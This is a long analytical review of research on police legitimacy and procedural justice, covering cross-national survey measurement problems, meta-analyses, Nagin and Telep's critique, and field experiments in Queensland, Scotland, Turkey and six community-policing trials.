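Bačak and Apel looked at an earlier step in Tyler's theory, in which encounters with officers shape beliefs about the police. They reasoned that communist police had existed largely to protect the ruling party, using secret surveillance and informers, and that some of this legacy had survived the transition to democracy. People in formerly communist countries would expect bad treatment, so a good encounter might impress them more than people elsewhere.

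They compared 11 post-communist countries with 15 established democracies, leaving out Israel and Cyprus. Their established democracies include Greece, Spain and Portugal, which were dictatorships until the 1970s, and all of Germany, whose eastern part was communist until 1990.

Interviewers asked respondents whether the police had stopped, approached or contacted them in the past two years, and how satisfied they were with their treatment. Such contact was about 10 percentage points more common in the established democracies, where people were also somewhat more satisfied with their treatment. The share of respondents reporting contact ranged from 16% in Bulgaria to 50% in Finland.

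The table below, calculated from Bačak and Apel's coefficients, shows how far people with a recent contact differed in their view of police legitimacy from people in the same region without one. The differences are in standard deviations. The legitimacy score combines duty, alignment and the belief that the police act lawfully.

| Satisfaction with the last contact | Established democracies | Post-communist countries |
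|---|---|---|
| Very dissatisfied | −0.56 | −0.81 |
| Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Satisfied | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Very satisfied | +0.20 | +0.47 |

In the established democracies, people who were satisfied with their last police contact saw the police as no more legitimate than people who had no contact. This may be because they expected good treatment, as a Dutch driver might expect a polite explanation with her speeding ticket. In the post-communist countries, satisfied people saw the police as more legitimate than people without contact did, and very satisfied people saw them as much more legitimate. Very bad experiences were also more strongly associated with low legitimacy there.

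Distrust of the police may cause some of the dissatisfaction with police contact, rather than result from it. A Bulgarian who already thinks the police are crooks will probably be dissatisfied with any officer who stops him, however polite. The kinds of contact people have with the police also vary by country. Jackson, Pooler and colleagues warn that the high Finnish figure may reflect the wider range of jobs police do there, not more street and traffic stops. Bačak and Apel describe their study as exploratory and do not claim to have shown causation.

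Their results seem to conflict with those of the 30-country study, which found that fairness matters most where the police have a good reputation. Personal treatment was more strongly linked to legitimacy in the post-communist countries, where opinions of the police are generally lower.

Both could be true if they concern different steps. An encounter might change a Ukrainian's beliefs about police fairness more than a Dane's, while those beliefs affect the Ukrainian's view of police legitimacy less. The difference between the regions should then be smaller for legitimacy than for beliefs about the police, but Bačak and Apel's coefficients don't show this. In the post-communist countries, each extra point of satisfaction was 1.6 times as strongly associated with beliefs about the police (0.35 compared with 0.22) and 1.7 times as strongly associated with legitimacy (0.32 compared with 0.19).

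This is not a decisive objection to the 30-country study. Bačak and Apel's measure of beliefs, which they call fairness, combines effectiveness, procedural fairness and distributive justice, so their result may partly reflect good encounters making people think the police are competent. The post-communist countries are also not the same group as the countries where people think the police are unfair. Estonia, for example, ranked 12th of 26 on procedural fairness, ahead of France and Greece.

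## Are the surveys measuring the same thing in every country?

The European Social Survey used the same questions for everyone, but most researchers in Africa and Asia wrote their own or adapted American ones. Researchers also counted different attitudes as legitimacy, which may explain part of the contrast between New York and Lahore, for example.

### Five ways to measure legitimacy

Jackson sorts studies of police legitimacy into five groups according to what they measure.

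| What counts as legitimacy | Examples |
|---|---|
| The answer to one question about trust or confidence in the police | Boateng's study of African countries |
| One scale, of either trust or the duty to obey | Accra (trust), the 2017 Chinese survey (duty) |
| One score that combines trust and duty | Sunshine and Tyler's New York surveys |
| Two separate scales, one for duty and one for trust or normative alignment | Lahore, South Africa, Japan, the European Social Survey |
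| Four scales, for procedural justice, distributive justice, effectiveness and lawfulness | The student surveys in the United States and Ghana |

The choice of measure can determine which account a survey supports. The Lahore survey would have supported the instrumental account if it had asked only about trust, and the normative account if it had asked only about duty. In Japan, asking only about duty would have favoured effectiveness instead.

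A combined legitimacy score hides differences between its parts. Jackson describes two national surveys of Americans that kept these parts separate. In one, felt obligation predicted compliance with the law better than trust or normative alignment did. In the other, trust predicted compliance but obligation did not. If the researchers had combined the parts into one score, both surveys would probably have shown only that legitimacy predicts compliance.

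A single question is even harder to interpret. The criminologists Francis Boateng and Zachary Buckner compared police legitimacy in 29 Asian countries. They defined legitimacy as a genuine belief that an institution has the authority to regulate one's conduct, but they measured it by confidence in the police. By that measure, it was highest in Qatar, Uzbekistan and Jordan. A man in Tashkent may be confident that the police would find his stolen car without thinking they have any right to tell him what to do. Jackson notes that another researcher asked nearly the same question in 16 European countries and described the answers as a measure of trust.

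Country rankings also depend on the measure of legitimacy. In the European survey, the Israeli police rank among the most legitimate on the duty to obey but among the least legitimate on normative alignment.

### Is effectiveness a source of legitimacy or part of it?

Researchers who use the four scales can't ask whether fairness or effectiveness is the main source of legitimacy, because they count both as parts of it. In their 2012 case for this approach, which Tankebe and colleagues summarise, Bottoms and Tankebe describe legitimacy as a continuing dialogue in which the police claim a right to their power, the public responds, and the police adjust their claims. What people mean by rightful power can therefore differ between societies. In democracies, though, they think it always has four elements: the police follow the law, distribute service and penalties fairly, treat people and reach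 decisions fairly, and protect the public effectively.

The controversial element is effectiveness, which most researchers treat as a matter of self-interest. Bottoms and Tankebe reply that people can want protection for moral reasons. A man who names a robber to collect a reward acts from self-interest, but a woman who says the police have no right to give orders on her street while they fail to protect it from robbers is stating a condition the police must meet to deserve obedience.

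Bottoms and Tankebe also exclude the duty to obey from their definition of legitimacy. People may feel obliged to obey because they are afraid or see no alternative, as Tankebe had suspected of people in Accra. Bottoms and Tankebe treat the duty as one result of legitimacy that helps explain why people cooperate and comply.

Tyler and his followers treat effectiveness as a possible source of legitimacy, and think researchers have to find out how much it matters in each country. They can agree that the woman on the unprotected street is making a moral judgement. They would object only to making that judgement part of the definition of legitimacy before asking people what they think.

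The disagreement affects how we should interpret the surveys from poorer countries. Police effectiveness predicts trust in Lahore and a sense of duty in South Africa, but some respondents may be thinking of what the police owe everyone, not of what they themselves stand to gain. The coefficient for effectiveness doesn't separate these motives, so it isn't a measure of self-interest alone, or clear support for the instrumental account.

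### What factor analysis can show

Tankebe tried to settle the matter by applying confirmatory factor analysis to survey data from London. This technique starts from the hypothesis that a few beliefs that cannot be observed directly, called factors, influence people's answers.

Suppose a questionnaire asks how often police officers are respectful, make impartial decisions and explain themselves. If the answers reflect a single belief about fairness, someone who answers one of these questions favourably should usually answer the others favourably too. Her answers should be less closely related to her view of how well the police catch burglars, which reflects a belief about effectiveness. The software calculates the correlations that this model implies and compares them with those in the survey data. The closer the two sets are, the better the model fits. On one common index of fit, the best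 score is 1, and researchers generally look for at least 0.95.

Tankebe (2013), in *Viewing Things Differently*, proposed a model of legitimacy with four factors: procedural fairness, distributive fairness, lawfulness and effectiveness. The model fitted well, with a fit index of 0.97, but so did a version without effectiveness. Tankebe concluded that effectiveness was a component of legitimacy, not merely a source of it, because including it had not worsened the fit. Legitimacy in this sense predicted cooperation directly and through the duty to obey.

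In 2018, Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise in a large Chinese city. They thought that people in an authoritarian state might feel forced to obey, in which case questions about duty would be a poor measure of legitimacy. They used Tankebe's four factors and placed another above them, labelled "legitimacy", to explain why the four were correlated. The index was 0.98, and they concluded that the data supported Tankebe.

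They had analysed the same survey, with nearly the same questions, in their 2017 paper, which came out largely in favour of Tyler.

### The objection from Jackson and Bradford

Jackson and Bradford argued in 2019 that one survey could support both theories because factor analysis can't show which is right. If a researcher changes the label on the top factor in the Chinese model from "legitimacy" to "possible sources of legitimacy", the index is still 0.98, because the label plays no part in the calculation. The researcher could then claim, on the same evidence, that Tyler was right and Tankebe was wrong.

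To take an example from outside policing, a survey might find that people who exercise also tend to eat well, sleep well and avoid cigarettes. A factor analysis could show that these four habits are distinct and go together, but not whether they cause good health or are what good health consists of. Testing whether they are causes would require a separate measure of health.

Jackson and Bradford also found it hard to imagine a result that would have counted against the component view. If Tankebe's model had fitted the data badly, the most likely explanation would have been that some questions reflected more than one belief.

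They then fitted a similar model in 30 countries, using data from the European survey for 28 of them and from national surveys for the United States and South Africa. The model had the same four judgements as Tankebe's, but it used a single score each for distributive justice and lawfulness and had no top factor. It fitted adequately in every country. Jackson and Bradford think this shows only that criminologists have written decent questions about four beliefs that tend to go together. If good fit were proof of what legitimacy is, we would have to conclude that it consists of the same four things in Denmark, Russia and South Africa.

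The strength of the connections varied a good deal. The correlation between fairness and effectiveness ranged from 0.45 in one country to 0.77 in another. Where it is 0.77, a survey has little to go on when it tries to separate the two influences. The correlation between distributive justice and lawfulness ranged from 0.06 to 0.42. At 0.06 the two are practically unrelated, and it would be odd to describe them there as expressions of a single attitude. (Both scores are crude, however, which tends to lower correlations.)

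A fixed list of components can also leave out things that matter to people. Jackson and Bradford give the example of white Americans who approve of the police because they target black people, and think it proper that they do. A researcher who defines legitimacy by the four judgements would miss this approval unless it affected one of them. Jackson also reports a British survey in which people's alignment with the police depended partly on whether they thought officers respected the limits of their authority. For example, a man may find the officer who searches his bag polite, lawful and efficient, but still think the contents are none of the officer's business.

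### The replies

The *Asian Journal of Criminology* published the Chinese study, the criticism of it, and several replies. In one of them, *The Measurement of Legitimacy*, Cao and Graham (2019) concede that factor analysis can't distinguish the sources of legitimacy from its components. But they deny that Sun and colleagues relied on it alone, since the definition came from Bottoms and Tankebe's theory.

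Cao and Graham are mainly concerned with how researchers should test theories abroad. Jackson and Bradford had accused Sun and colleagues of imposing an English definition on the Chinese. Cao and Graham answer that every test of a theory starts with a definition, and that a good concept should apply in more than one culture. They suggest that Jackson and Bradford, by appealing to cultural sensitivity, may be treating the Chinese as "the others". That charge is unfair, because Jackson and Bradford made the same criticism of Tankebe's study of Londoners.

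Cao and Graham are right that researchers may bring a definition of legitimacy to their surveys. Tyler's followers do this when they measure legitimacy by duty and alignment. But their definition leaves open what people base their judgement on, so respondents in Shanghai can turn out to care about different things from respondents in Chicago.

The reply is weakest where Cao and Graham say that Jackson and Bradford have unintentionally shown Tankebe's measure to be valid in all 30 countries. If a good fit in China isn't evidence for one label over the other, a good fit in 30 countries isn't either, as another contributor to the exchange pointed out.

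They also argue that Sun and colleagues could tell which component mattered most. Lawfulness had the largest coefficient on the top factor, followed by distributive justice, procedural justice and effectiveness. Each coefficient shows how closely one judgement goes with the other three. Nobody asked respondents to decide overall whether the police deserve obedience, so the coefficients don't show how much weight people give to lawfulness in that decision.

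In *Response to Criticism*, Cao complained that reviewers had misinterpreted the reply and urged criminologists to nurture new approaches instead of uniting against them. *The Anatomy of Police Legitimacy* has since proposed a modified dialogue model.

Jackson and Bradford have the better argument about method, but it doesn't refute Bottoms and Tankebe, whose case for counting effectiveness as part of legitimacy is moral and conceptual. Factor analysis doesn't strengthen or weaken that case. To compare fairness with effectiveness, though, researchers need a measure of legitimacy that includes neither. Duty and alignment come closer to this than the four scales do, provided that the duty questions measure moral obligation and not fear.

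### Overlapping questions

Even researchers who treat legitimacy as separate from fairness and effectiveness can word their questions about it in ways that also measure one of the other two. Jackson gives an example from a survey of Muslims in London about the policing of terrorism. One question about legitimacy asked whether people trusted the police to make decisions that were "good for everyone". The questions about fairness included whether officers took people's needs and concerns into account. A woman who thinks the police ignore people like her will probably answer both unfavourably. The survey then records a link between unfairness and low legitimacy, although she has more or less given the same opinion twice.

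Overlap of this kind favours the normative account, but overlap can also favour explanations based on police effectiveness. In Lahore, a question about trust resembled one about effectiveness. In a survey conducted mostly in Jerusalem, the researchers went further and defined legitimate police partly as those whom people trust to do their job effectively. Under such a definition, effectiveness should predict legitimacy.

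Jackson recommends measuring alignment instead of trust, because asking whether the police share respondents' sense of right and wrong doesn't presuppose any particular standard. His reasoning seems right for that question, but the European survey's question about supporting how the police usually act is open to the same complaint as the trust questions.

### How spread changes a coefficient

Even with good questions, comparing countries would still be difficult because most of these studies report standardised coefficients, which depend partly on how much opinions differ among the people surveyed.

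In two hypothetical cities, Easton and Weston, people rate police effectiveness and police legitimacy from 0 to 10. People respond to effectiveness in the same way in both cities. Other things being equal, a person who rates effectiveness one point higher rates legitimacy half a point higher.

In Easton, everyone gets much the same service, so opinions of effectiveness have a standard deviation of 1 point. In Weston, the police guard the rich districts and neglect the poor ones, and the standard deviation is 3 points. Legitimacy has a standard deviation of 2.5 points in both cities. The standardised coefficient is the effect multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictor and divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.

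| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one extra point of effectiveness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread of opinions of effectiveness | 1 | 3 |
| Spread of legitimacy | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6 |

Effectiveness looks three times as important in Weston as in Easton. If the standardised coefficient for fairness were 0.4 in both cities, a researcher would report that fairness matters more than effectiveness in Easton but less than effectiveness in Weston. Readers might then look to Weston's culture for an explanation, when the only difference between the cities is how unevenly the police do their job.

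The standardised figures correctly show that opinions of effectiveness account for more of the disagreement about the police in Weston, but they can't show that people there care more about effectiveness.

The same caution applies to the real coefficients. The coefficient for effectiveness in Lahore was much larger than the one for police performance in New York, but differences in the spread of answers could have widened or narrowed that gap, even apart from the differences in the questions. Unstandardised coefficients would avoid this problem only if a point on the scale meant the same thing in both places.

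### Measurement equivalence

Whether it does is a matter of measurement equivalence, the condition that the same questions capture the same concept in the same way in different countries. Statisticians distinguish three levels of it, each stricter than the one before:

- **Same structure.** The same questions belong together everywhere. Questions about respect and impartial decisions, for example, reflect one belief about fairness in each country.
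- **Same sensitivity.** A given change in the belief changes the answers by the same amount everywhere. Researchers need this to compare the effects of fairness and effectiveness between countries.
- **Same starting point.** People who hold the same belief give the same answer everywhere. Researchers need this to compare national averages.

The European survey includes a question about how often the police explain their decisions when asked. A driver in Helsinki may well have asked an officer why he stopped her. In a country where asking an officer for reasons is dangerous, people have little experience to draw on and may guess. Their answers would then be a poorer measure of how fair they think the police are, and fairness would look less important to legitimacy than it is. A separate problem arises if people in different countries use the answer options differently. If Greeks say "very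 often" where Finns with the same opinion say "often", the Greek average will be too high by comparison, but fairness may still predict legitimacy equally well in both countries.

Identical wording doesn't guarantee that a question measures the same thing in every country, and researchers have only partly tested whether the questions in these scales do. Jackson and Bradford's 30-country analysis suggests that questions about fairness and effectiveness have the same structure in each country. But they fitted the model to each country separately and didn't require the questions to be equally sensitive, across countries, to the attitudes they measure.

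The results give some reason to doubt that the surveys measure the same thing in every country. The underlying belief explained as little as 20% of the variation in a country's answers to an effectiveness question, and as much as 80%. For fairness, the range was 35% to 88%. These percentages also depend on how much opinions vary, so they don't prove that answers are more sensitive to the belief in some countries than in others. The analysis also left out duty and alignment, so we can't use it to judge whether the legitimacy scales are equivalent across countries.

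Jackson and colleagues took a different approach to the European data in 2013. They first estimated each country's level of trust and legitimacy by assuming that every question worked the same way in every country. Then they dropped the assumption for one question at a time to see whether the estimates changed. This is a sensible check on a ranking of countries, but it doesn't test whether fairness has a stronger effect, relative to effectiveness, in some countries than in others.

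Schaap and Scheepers (2014), in *Comparing Citizens' Trust in the Police Across European Countries*, tested trust in the police alongside trust in other legal and political institutions. They reasoned that if trust in the police relates differently to trust in the other institutions in one country, people there may mean something different by it. They noted that international studies of trust in the police generally ignore whether their comparisons are valid. Their test covers only trust, so it does not show whether the questions about fairness and duty are equivalent across countries.

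Even the structure of legitimacy may vary across Africa. In the thesis on 27 countries, the parts of legitimacy were more closely related in some countries than in others. If the structure does vary, a combined legitimacy score would mean different things in different countries.

Better survey questions may help. In *The Hidden Measurement Crisis in Criminology*, Graham, Cullen and Link used several surveys to develop a ten-question scale of procedural justice in policing. They relied on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question distinguishes between people with more and less favourable views. They intend the scale for new surveys and for judging existing measures. Researchers would still have to check that it works the same way in different countries.

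The best comparisons so far come from a handful of studies that Jackson identifies in the United States, Britain, South Africa, Japan and the European Union. These studies measured legitimacy as duty and alignment and asked about police conduct in the same way. Fairness was the stronger predictor of both parts of legitimacy in the United States and Britain, but not in Japan or South Africa. Differences in wording therefore can't explain why South Africa departs from the American pattern, although they may still explain some of the results from Accra, Lahore and the Chinese cities.

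## Does legitimacy change what people do, or only what they say?

Even when researchers ask the same questions in every country, they usually learn only what people say about themselves. Surveys of cooperation mostly ask whether people would help the police. Surveys of compliance ask which offences people have committed, and the answers include only those they remember and are willing to admit.

People can give such answers without having to act on them. A man may tell an interviewer that he would give evidence in court, then withhold what he saw when detectives ring about a stabbing outside his building. Even the crime victims in Trinidad and Tobago were reporting their own behaviour. The villagers in the Punjab courts experiment did give away real money, but giving money away isn't the same as obeying a court.

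Self-reports can also make legitimacy and compliance appear linked when they are not. People who respect the police may be more embarrassed to admit that they drive after drinking, so they may report doing it less even if they do it as often as others.

### What one survey can't show about cause

Cause and effect may be reversed in the link between legitimacy and compliance, as they may be between distrust and bribery in Lahore. A boy who shoplifts is more likely to have met the police after being caught, and he may resent them for it. He may also tell himself that the police are crooks to avoid feeling bad about stealing.

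Something else may cause people both to see authority as legitimate and to comply with it. Boys with little self-control, for example, may be more likely to steal and to fall out with anyone in authority. If self-control has a standardised effect of 0.6 on both perceived legitimacy and compliance, and nothing else connects the two, they will still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, slightly more than the 0.34 that Tankebe and colleagues found among American students. Researchers can hold self-control constant if they have measured it, but they can't do this for causes they haven't thought of.

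Path models can't show whether legitimacy causes compliance, because researchers choose the direction of the causal arrows from theory. A model with arrows from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance would fit the same correlations equally well if both arrows were reversed.

### Pooled studies of compliance

A 2019 meta-analysis combined the results of 64 studies and 95 samples into an overall estimate. The research dated from 1990 to early 2018 and covered courts, prisons and tax offices as well as the police. It included surveys from Ghana, Nigeria and China.

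The analysts estimated how strongly fairness was linked to legitimacy, legitimacy to compliance, and fairness directly to compliance with legitimacy held constant. All three links were statistically significant, though the direct one was fairly weak. When the analysts kept only longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, the first two links remained significant but the direct link did not.

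Tyler's theory does not require a direct link between fairness and compliance, because it holds that fairness affects compliance through legitimacy. The longitudinal results therefore count less against the theory than against the simpler claim that courteous treatment makes people obey regardless of whether they think an authority has a right to its power.

The results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular country. One group of studies also showed modest signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished.

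### Following offenders over time

Longitudinal studies can show that an attitude came before an offence, which makes it less likely that the offence caused the attitude. *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2017), a quarterly research digest, summarises two American examples.

In one of them, Glenn Walters used data on 1,142 men aged 18 to 20 from Pathways to Desistance, a long-running study of young offenders. Men who saw the law as less legitimate were more willing to excuse wrongdoing, which psychologists call moral disengagement, and this willingness predicted later offending. When Walters tested perceived fairness instead of legitimacy, its indirect effect on offending through moral disengagement was not statistically significant.

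In the other, Adam Fine and colleagues studied 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 who had just been arrested for the first time. Boys who thought badly of the justice system were more likely to offend again, but only if they were psychologically mature. This makes sense if legitimacy works by giving people a reason to hold back, because a boy who acts on impulse may offend before he thinks of any reason not to.

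An earlier American study of men who had committed domestic violence linked fair treatment by police to less offending afterwards. But officers may find it easier to be fair to a calm, apologetic man, and such a man may be less likely to hit his wife again however they treat him. Following people over time doesn't rule out this kind of explanation.

### Pooled studies of fairness and legitimacy

A larger 2023 meta-analysis covers 123 studies of the police with 200,966 participants. The analysts examined what correlates with legitimacy rather than its effects, so the results concern only attitudes. The average correlation between fairness and legitimacy was 0.41.

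The correlation was stronger in countries that score higher on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. It was also somewhat stronger in younger samples. A country's level of democracy and the respondents' sex and ethnicity made no detectable difference.

This supports the impression from Ghana and South Africa that fairness counts for less in poorer countries. However, the analysts did not pool results on effectiveness, so they can't show that effectiveness replaces fairness there. They also used each country's recent development score, even for surveys that were many years old, and included only research in English.

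The same meta-analysis tested Tyler and Lind's explanation that fairness matters because respectful treatment shows people they belong to the community the police represent. Nineteen samples, with 26,169 people, had measured how strongly respondents identified with such a group or with the police. Fairness had a direct effect of 0.43 on legitimacy and an indirect effect of 0.08 through identity, so identity accounted for only about 15% of the total effect. Most of these samples came from Britain and Australia, so researchers have done little to test the explanation in the countries where the theory does worst.

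In *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*, Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2024) pooled 118 estimates from research on governments rather than the police. Across 69 samples with 50,814 respondents, they found an average correlation of 0.43 between the perceived fairness of political authorities and favourable attitudes to politicians, institutions and decisions.

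The correlation was 0.41 in democracies and 0.48 in authoritarian and partly authoritarian states, a gap that could be due to chance. If fair procedures appealed only to people who grew up with democracy, we would expect a higher correlation in democracies. But fear may have inflated the higher figure, as it may have inflated the correlations in the Chinese police surveys.

How researchers measured fairness made a clearer difference. Some asked people how fair a procedure was overall, while others asked about features such as voice and neutrality and added up the answers. The average correlation was 0.49 with one method and 0.37 with the other, but the article is inconsistent about which method produced which figure.

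Gulevich and colleagues left out protest, the political behaviour that might have shown whether unfairness moves people to act. They mention a separate meta-analysis in which a sense of injustice was one of four main influences on whether people protest. But researchers who study protest rarely distinguish an unfair procedure from an unfair result, so their findings usually don't show whether people protesting a pension cut, for example, are angry about how it was passed or about the cut itself.

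### Nagin and Telep's critique

These correlations have influenced policy. In 2015, a task force appointed by the American president told police departments that people are more likely to obey the law when they believe those enforcing it have the right to do so. Two years later, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that the evidence didn't justify such advice.

Nagin and Telep accepted that people who think the police are fair tend to see them as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate tend to obey the law. They objected that nobody had shown what happens when a police force changes its policies. To justify recommending such changes, researchers would have to show that new policies make officers treat people better, and that people then see the police as more legitimate and break the law less as a result.

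Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies in a range of settings provided enough evidence to go ahead with reforms. According to Nagin and Telep's rejoinder, he agreed that causal evidence was scarce for policing itself. The remaining disagreement was mostly about what to tell policymakers, and Nagin and Telep wanted to say plainly that the evidence was weak.

Experiments from other settings are doubtful evidence here, partly because they don't all agree. *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* describes research in which students read about different university procedures for handling sexual assault complaints. Those who read about fair procedures were more willing to cooperate with the authorities, even when the outcome went against them. It also describes an experiment with 80 people on whether juries should have a say in sentencing. Giving juries a say didn't make the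 courts seem more legitimate, but a harsher sentence did. In both cases, people were also responding to a description, with nothing at stake for themselves.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, explain that their criticism goes beyond the shortage of randomised trials. They think people's views of the police build up over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighbourhood and family as well as from encounters with officers. A young man in Baltimore whose father and uncles have all told him about beatings in the back of a police van is unlikely to change his mind about the police because one officer called him "sir".

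This is a good argument against expecting much from a short training course, but it doesn't show that legitimacy has no effect on behaviour. The young man's low opinion of the police may strongly influence whether he gives them information, and that influence may be even stronger because his opinion is so hard to change.

Nagin and Telep also doubt that fair policing can reduce crimes such as robbery and burglary, because people accept the laws against these crimes whatever they think of the police. If they are right, legitimacy should matter most for rules that people see little point in, such as a low speed limit on an empty road, and less for the serious crimes that governments care more about. That would fit Tyler's Chicago study, which was about minor offences such as littering.

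By 2020, Nagin and Telep had seen some evidence that training in procedural justice could change officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of it could improve the public's view of the police. They still found no good evidence that procedural justice reduced crime. They support fair treatment anyway, because they think people are entitled to it whether or not it makes them more law-abiding.

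Thacher, in *The limits of procedural justice*, adds that research has provided little evidence that fair procedures increase cooperation more than fair outcomes do. He also warns that tactics which gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny. For example, a courteous officer may persuade a man to agree to a search that he has a right to refuse, and it isn't obvious that the man's cooperation is a good thing.

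### Programmes meant to raise legitimacy

Some evaluations compare people or places that received a police programme with others that didn't. In *Legitimacy in Policing*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) found 41 independent evaluations suitable for a meta-analysis. The programmes evaluated either aimed to improve police legitimacy or used at least one principle of procedural justice.

The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. If half the people in a comparison group cooperate, an odds ratio of 1.62 means that about 62% of those in the programme do.

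| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or confidence | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 1.99 |
| Compliance or cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13 to 2.32 |
| Legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85 to 2.95 |
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |

The programmes increased compliance and cooperation, but only eight evaluations measured either. The estimated effect on legitimacy is about as large but much less certain, so the programmes may have had no effect on it. It is therefore unclear whether people cooperated more because they saw the police as more legitimate.

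The programmes also differed from one another and usually did several things at once. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (2013), the journal version of the review, lists studies of neighbourhood watch, meetings between offenders and victims, and Weed and Seed, an American programme that combined crackdowns on violent crime with neighbourhood services. If residents of a Weed and Seed district became more cooperative, it may have been because they liked how officers spoke to them or because they were glad the drug dealers had gone. The second explanation belongs to the instrumental account.

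Mazerolle and colleagues also looked at reoffending. Evaluations using police records or offenders' own reports found no effect. Others found that repeat victimization fell by 0.13 of a standard deviation. The reviewers call this a large decrease, but it is small by the usual standards.

The journal version leaves out these results and presents the review as evidence that such policing is an important step towards controlling crime. That conclusion is too strong, because the review's figures on reoffending show no effect.

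### Three roadside experiments

The most direct answer to Nagin and Telep is an experiment that randomises fair treatment itself. Mazerolle's team ran the best-known one in Queensland, Australia, between December 2009 and June 2010. Police there stop drivers at roadblocks and breathalyse them whether or not they seem drunk. The team randomly assigned 30 of these operations to use a new script and another 30 to run as usual.

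An ordinary breath test took about 20 seconds and involved little conversation. CrimeSolutions, a US government service that rates crime programmes, describes the script in its profile *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*. Officers told drivers that the stop was random (neutrality), explained their worries about drink-driving (trustworthy motives), asked for the drivers' own ideas (voice), and thanked them at the end (respect). The officers carried the script on a card and had a ten-minute briefing before each shift.

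Every driver received a questionnaire to post back, and 13% returned it. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (2012) reports that drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the police (by 0.18 of a standard deviation) and said they had complied slightly more during the stop (0.07). They were also more likely to say that the stop had changed their views on drink-driving (18% compared with 15%).

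The compliance result is much weaker than it sounds, because the researchers asked drivers whether they had done what the officer told them during the test. Nearly everyone presumably takes a breath test when surrounded by police cars. The researchers did not check whether the drivers drank less before driving home the following weekend.

The results for attitudes are also ambiguous. As CrimeSolutions points out, the questionnaire asked whether the stop had changed people's views of drink-driving and the police, but not in which direction. A driver who found the police patronising as a result of the stop would have answered yes. Officers also talked about deaths on the road, according to Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*. That could change someone's view of drink-driving without making the police seem any fairer.

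MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the experiment in Scotland during a road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. Scottish police may not breathalyse drivers at random, so officers made vehicle safety checks instead. The researchers matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and assigned one unit in each pair to the new approach. Officers in those units had a list of messages to include in every conversation and a leaflet to hand out. The researchers surveyed drivers before and after the change so that they could compare trends.

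The new approach seems to have backfired. Drivers' satisfaction, and their sense that officers had treated them fairly, improved over the campaign in the comparison areas but not in the areas with the new approach. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. Neither general trust in the police nor police legitimacy changed detectably.

Only 816 drivers replied, 6.6% of those who received a questionnaire, and two of the comparison units supplied 39% of the replies. This is weak evidence that fair treatment does harm, but better evidence that a checklist doesn't reliably do good. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to put drivers at ease, and at least 80% of drivers gave favourable answers to every question about the encounter. A driver who has been chatting pleasantly with an officer may find it odd when the officer starts working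 through a list of messages.

Researchers in Adana, in southern Turkey, studied a harder setting: drivers stopped for speeding. They randomly assigned drivers to a routine stop or to one that followed procedural justice principles. Drivers in the second group thought better of the encounter, but their general opinion of traffic officers did not clearly improve. CrimeSolutions rates the Turkish programme "ineffective" and the Queensland one "promising".

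| | Queensland | Scotland | Adana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the stop | Random breath test | Road safety check | Speeding |
| What officers added | A script based on procedural justice | A list of messages and a leaflet | Treatment based on procedural justice |
| Drivers' view of the encounter | Better | Worse than in comparison areas | Better |
| Drivers' view of the police in general | Some changed, direction unclear | No detectable effect | No clear improvement |

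In all three experiments the researchers looked for changes in what drivers thought, so the results can't show whether legitimacy alters behaviour. But they make it doubtful that one courteous stop increases legitimacy much.

### How large an effect should one expect?

Even if every link in Tyler's theory is real, one courteous stop should hardly affect how well people obey the law. Suppose a script improves drivers' opinion of police fairness by 0.2 of a standard deviation, about as much as the Queensland script raised satisfaction. Suppose also that the effect of fairness on legitimacy is 0.4, close to the pooled correlation, and that the effect of legitimacy on compliance is 0.2, close to the result of the 2001 New York survey. Compliance would then rise by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016 of a standard deviation.

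A trial would need about 61,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. In Queensland, 1,097 drivers who heard the script returned a usable questionnaire. A trial of that size would very probably find no effect on compliance even if the theory were correct.

For the same reason, a police chief shouldn't expect a script at roadblocks to visibly reduce drink-driving. Larger effects would have to come from many encounters over several years, including those that people hear about from their friends. Nagin and Telep say opinions of the police form in roughly this way, but encounters over several years are much harder to randomise than a script. Most police forces couldn't even track such a change. *Beyond traditional conceptions of policing and crime control* points out that cities don't systematically measure how officers treat people, and proposes using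 body-worn cameras and surveys of people who have dealt with the police.

### Community policing in six countries

The largest police experiments outside rich countries tested a different reform, community policing. Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) describe the six coordinated trials, including the disappointing one in Pakistan, in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*. The others took place in Medellín in Colombia, Santa Catarina in Brazil, Monrovia in Liberia, rural Uganda and Sorsogon in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned areas to receive more community policing or to carry on as before. The programmes reached about 9 million people.

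Unlike most researchers in this field, they measured crime and behaviour as well as attitudes. They also registered their plan for combining the results in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Community policing did not build trust, reduce crime or increase cooperation with the police.

These trials test community policing, though, rather than procedural justice. Procedural justice concerns how officers treat people, so an officer who stops a motorcyclist in Monrovia would explain why and listen to his answer. In community policing, officers patrol on foot, hold public meetings and try to solve the problems that residents raise, but they can do all of this and still be rude to the people they stop.

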